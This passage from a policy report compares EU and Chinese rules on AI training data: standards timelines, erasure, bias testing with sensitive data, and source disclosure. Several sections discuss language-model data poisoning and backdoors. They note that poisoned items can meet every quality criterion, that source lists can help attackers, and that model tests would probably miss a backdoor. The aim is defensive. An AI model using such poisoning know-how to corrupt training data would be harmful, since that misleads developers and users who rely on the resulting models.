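| High-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act will therefore take full effect only in 2028, as the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) confirms. Even then, many older systems will be exempt. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A tumour detector trained on badly documented data and launched in July 2028 could remain on sale for years.

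Late standards were a main reason for the delay. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists the quality-management standard EN 18286 as published in July 2026. Three standards that matter more for training data were still in development: prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity and prEN 18283 on bias. CEN/CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) gives an overview of existing standards for companies that want to prepare, but it is a technical report, so following it gives no presumption of conformity.

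The dataset standard will follow the wording of Article 10 closely. It will define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, and set requirements for collecting and preparing data, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page about the project from the German standards body DIN. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, by James Davenport, includes a June 2025 outline of the standard with one clause on poisoned data and another on poisoned annotations. Both clauses refer to the cybersecurity standard. Davenport chairs the group writing the dataset standard, so this split was probably deliberate. A developer will therefore need both standards to know what Europe expects it to do about poisoning.

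### ISO/IEC 5259 and its European version

An international series on data quality, ISO/IEC 5259, is already complete enough to use. CEN and CENELEC began adopting it in 2024, and their catalogue entries describe the four main parts:

- CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-1* (2024) supplies the vocabulary, with examples.
- CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024) defines measures of data quality and explains how to report them.
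- CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024) sets requirements for managing quality but leaves detailed methods and metrics to the organisation.
- CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes the working process for training and evaluation data, including how to organise labelling.

A developer could use Part 2 to choose a measure such as label accuracy, Part 3 to decide who is responsible for it, and Part 4 to fit the check into the annotators' work. The series does not set a minimum acceptable score.

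All four European drafts reached the public enquiry stage in November 2024. 第一财经's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026) relayed a state television report that European bodies had adopted Part 4, whose development Chinese experts had led. The report came from China's National Data Administration, the government agency for data policy, and described Part 4 as an important technical reference for AI compliance assessments in more than 30 European countries.

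The number of countries is consistent with CEN and CENELEC rules, which require national members to publish every European standard as a national standard. But "technical reference" is a weaker status than the headline suggests. Adoption makes Part 4 a European standard, but companies would gain a presumption of conformity with Article 10 only if it were cited in the Official Journal. The dataset standard prEN 18284 is more likely to be cited, because CEN and CENELEC are writing it for the AI Act.

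### Chinese data law

In China, the binding duties come from several laws, and the standards fill in the details. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is the basis for the consent rules in GB/T 45652. The Data Security Law of the same year requires companies to protect data throughout its life and to give more protection to data that could do more harm.

The interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply these duties to training. Providers must use lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and take effective steps to make training data more accurate, objective and diverse. They must write clear labelling rules, train their annotators and check samples of the labels. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain the source, size and type of its data and how it was labelled. Since January 2025, regulations on network data have also required providers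 to manage the security of training data. A company that chooses not to follow GB/T 45652 must therefore still meet the duties that the standard spells out.

The classification of data determines how strictly companies must protect it. The Data Security Law singles out "important data", which could threaten national security, the economy or public safety if leaked or altered. Companies that hold it must name someone responsible for it and carry out regular risk assessments. Developers have often had to guess which data qualifies. In November 2026, the national data standards committee released six draft standards for identifying important data, according to 新华网's *6项数据相关国家标准征求意见* (2026). One sets out general principles, and the others cover civil aviation, telecommunications, industry, aerospace and geographic information. Developers who train models on factory records will therefore get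 a catalogue to check the records against, but hospitals with CT scans will have only the general principles for now.

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court told judges to protect developers' rights in data that they have lawfully collected, created, bought or licensed. 人民网's *“说法”特别策划* (2026) gives the example of a company that spent almost three years building a collection of voice recordings, then found part of it on another firm's website. Records of origin would help such a company prove its claim, so developers have a commercial reason to keep them.

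### The draft opinions of November 2026

On 26 November 2026, the National Data Administration published draft opinions on data rules for AI, open for comment until 6 December. According to Xinhua, the draft contains twelve measures in three areas. As policy guidance, the opinions would not have the force of a statute, but they indicate how officials want to settle disputes over training data.

Under the National Data Administration's draft, a company that has the right to use data may train on it unless doing so would break a law or a contract or infringe someone's rights. If the contract does not specify a purpose for the data, training is allowed, so a seller who objects to training would have to prohibit it in the contract. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, contractors get no rights in the data they process for a client, so a labelling firm could not keep a customer's comparisons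 and sell them to a competitor.

A buyer could also point to an official certificate that records who holds rights in a dataset. Courts and regulators might treat the certificate as a sign that the buyer took reasonable care, and reduce the buyer's liability. This makes sense for disputes over ownership, but the certificate does not show that the data is clean, because the rightful owner of a poisoned dataset can still register it.

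The National Data Administration would "support" companies in keeping records of sources, permissions and processing, rather than require them to do so. It also calls for protection against poisoning, tampering and faked data but does not explain how to provide it. TC260's standards remain the main source of methods.

### Deleting personal data while keeping a trail

Suppose a customer's name and mobile number appear in a review on the bicycle shop's website, and the customer asks a developer to delete them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure in many situations, and China's personal information law gives them a similar right. But a developer who erases every trace can no longer show an investigator what the model was trained on. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten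 years.

The two duties conflict less than they appear to. The AI Act requires a description of the data, its origin and its preparation, but does not require anyone to store every item for a decade. The GDPR lets companies keep personal data that another law requires them to keep, but this exception would hardly justify storing the review itself. The developer can delete the text and keep a record that an item from that website was removed from the dataset on a certain date.

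If the dataset has a Merkle tree, the developer can also keep the deleted item's hash, so that the remaining items still match the final hash. But if the item is short, someone could recover it from its hash by trying every possibility. A Chinese mobile number, for example, has 11 digits and starts with 1, which leaves at most 10 billion possibilities. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second could try them all in 10 seconds. To prevent this, the developer can attach a long random value to each item before hashing it and delete that value along with the item.

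After deleting the review, the developer also has reason to keep the page's address on an exclusion list, because the next crawl may otherwise collect the review again. If the address contains a person's name, it is personal data, so honouring the deletion means keeping a small amount of the data the person wanted deleted. The rules leave the developer to decide the minimum it needs to keep.

The finished model is the biggest problem. Chen Bing and Wang Bingjiao point out that the right to be forgotten becomes much harder to enforce once a model has turned data into statistical knowledge in its parameters. China's personal information law partly addresses this by requiring companies to stop all processing except storage and protection when deletion is technically difficult. It is unclear whether running a model counts as processing the data it learned from.

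The authorities differ on what should happen to a model whose training data was unlawful. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, said in a 2024 opinion that regulators may order the deletion of a dataset or even of the model. The Chinese draft opinions would let a company keep its rights in the model once it has accepted its legal liability, as long as this breaks no law. This protects large investments, but a developer who expects to keep the model has less reason to check the data beforehand. European law may change, because the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* appeared.

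### Removing sensitive details while testing for bias

A developer who removes ethnicity from job applications protects the applicants' privacy but can no longer measure whether the hiring tool treats ethnic groups equally. The tool may still infer ethnicity from a name, school or dialect.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The July amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, and to companies that use high-risk systems. The permission now covers a general-purpose model developer testing whether a keyword filter removes one ethnic group's writing more often than another's, as the filter for the C4 dataset did. Testing for bias remains optional for these additional companies.

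The conditions are strict. The developer must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- limit reuse and apply state-of-the-art security, such as replacing names with codes
- control and document access
- keep the data from all other parties
- delete it once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- record why using the data was strictly necessary

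The amount of data is left open, and statistics pull in the opposite direction from privacy. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of majority applicants, and the developer wants to know whether the rate for a minority is below 24%, or 0.8 times as high. To measure the minority's rate to within about 6 percentage points, the developer needs

n ≈ 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.06² ≈ 224

minority applicants. If the minority makes up 5% of all applicants, this means asking about 4,500 people for their ethnicity. Asking only 1,000 would intrude on fewer people but yield about 50 minority applicants and a margin of about 13 points, too wide to detect the difference.

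Which data is necessary also depends on the question. An anonymous table of ethnicities and outcomes might be enough to measure the gap, but the developer also needs the applications to find out which phrases in them cause it. Davenport asked how a standard could define "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled", and invited help.

The ban on access by other parties protects applicants from a repeat of the Mercor incident but makes independent checks difficult. An outside auditor might count as another party, and nobody can repeat the test once the data is deleted. The developer should therefore keep the code, the totals for each group and the date of the test. These records need not identify anyone if the groups are large enough. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection bodies reviewed the proposal in January 2026 and wanted the permission to stay narrow,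 with strong safeguards.

China's standards on training data contain no comparable permission. The draft of the National Data Administration's *Implementation Plan for the Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026) forbids the illegal collection or use of sensitive data and, in the next sentence, calls for protection against bias throughout a dataset's construction. It does not explain how a developer should test for bias without the sensitive data. The developer would probably need separate consent from the people concerned, and those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

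### Publishing sources without helping attackers

The public summary under Article 53 lets authors see whether a developer has probably used their work. An attacker can also use it to choose where to plant false material. Under the Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and the top 10% of website domains by volume of text supplied. Smaller companies can list fewer domains.

For ordinary web data, this reveals little, because anyone can guess that a large model has learned from Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and Wikipedia publishes the schedule for its snapshots. Graf and colleagues used random pages to estimate the success of planted comments, without a list from any developer. The biggest websites are also unlikely to let their domain names lapse.

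The danger is greater when a developer names a small specialist dataset or a contractor. A few poisoned items can be enough to change a dataset of 2,000, and an intruder who knows which company labels the data can target that company. An exact list of selected items could also reveal the private data that guided the selection, as in the attacks by Wahdany and colleagues. The AI Act makes allowance for trade secrets in the public summary but has no explicit exception for security, so developers have to judge how much detail is safe.

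Publishing only the facts that the public needs, and withholding those that mainly help attackers, can reduce the security risk of disclosure. An author who wants to know whether their writing was used needs the name of a website, but not the date of the next crawl or the threshold of a filter. Detailed records can go to the EU's AI Office, which must keep them confidential. China relies almost entirely on private disclosure, since inspectors can ask for the sources but GB/T 45652 does not require anyone to publish them. This gives attackers less information, but it also prevents authors from checking whether their writing is in the data.

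Publishing hashes with a list of links avoids much of the conflict, because an attacker then gains little from knowing the addresses. Keeping the addresses secret would offer the same protection only if they stayed secret for years.

### Good scores for poisoned data

The criteria in Article 10 are that data be relevant, representative, complete and correct, and a poisoned item can meet all four. For example, a careful evaluator would have given full marks to the correct temperature conversion in the *Phantom Transfer* attack.

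The EU AI Act treats data quality and security as separate duties, so a high score for quality under Article 10 does not excuse a provider from the security requirements in Article 15(5). The unfinished standards make the boundary less clear. The dataset standard's clauses on poisoned data refer the assessor to another document, which the assessment contract may not cover. A customer should therefore ask for results under both documents.

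China's system has a similar split. The national guide to data standards, *国家数据标准体系建设指南*, puts the collection, labelling and synthesis of training data in one branch and security in another. The draft of the National Data Administration's dataset plan lists structural integrity, varied content, accurate labels and suitability for models as signs of quality. Evaluators would check the data and then test how well a model trained on it performs. The test could expose crude sabotage but would probably miss a backdoor.

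The draft plan also aims for "one evaluation, nationwide mutual recognition", so that a dataset tested in one province would not have to repeat the tests in another. This would save sellers a lot of money, but if one evaluation misses an attack, the attack could spread to every buyer who trusts the result. The government released a final version in June. MLex's *China to refine data rules for AI model training under new plan* (2026) describes it as the country's first national blueprint for AI-focused data development, so the evaluations could become common.

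Evaluators could make their certificates safer by including a hash of the exact dataset they tested. The certificate should also state separately whether anyone checked the data for poisoning, which methods they used, and how many planted test items those methods found. Neither Article 10 nor the Chinese draft plan requires this information, so for now buyers have to ask for it in their contracts.
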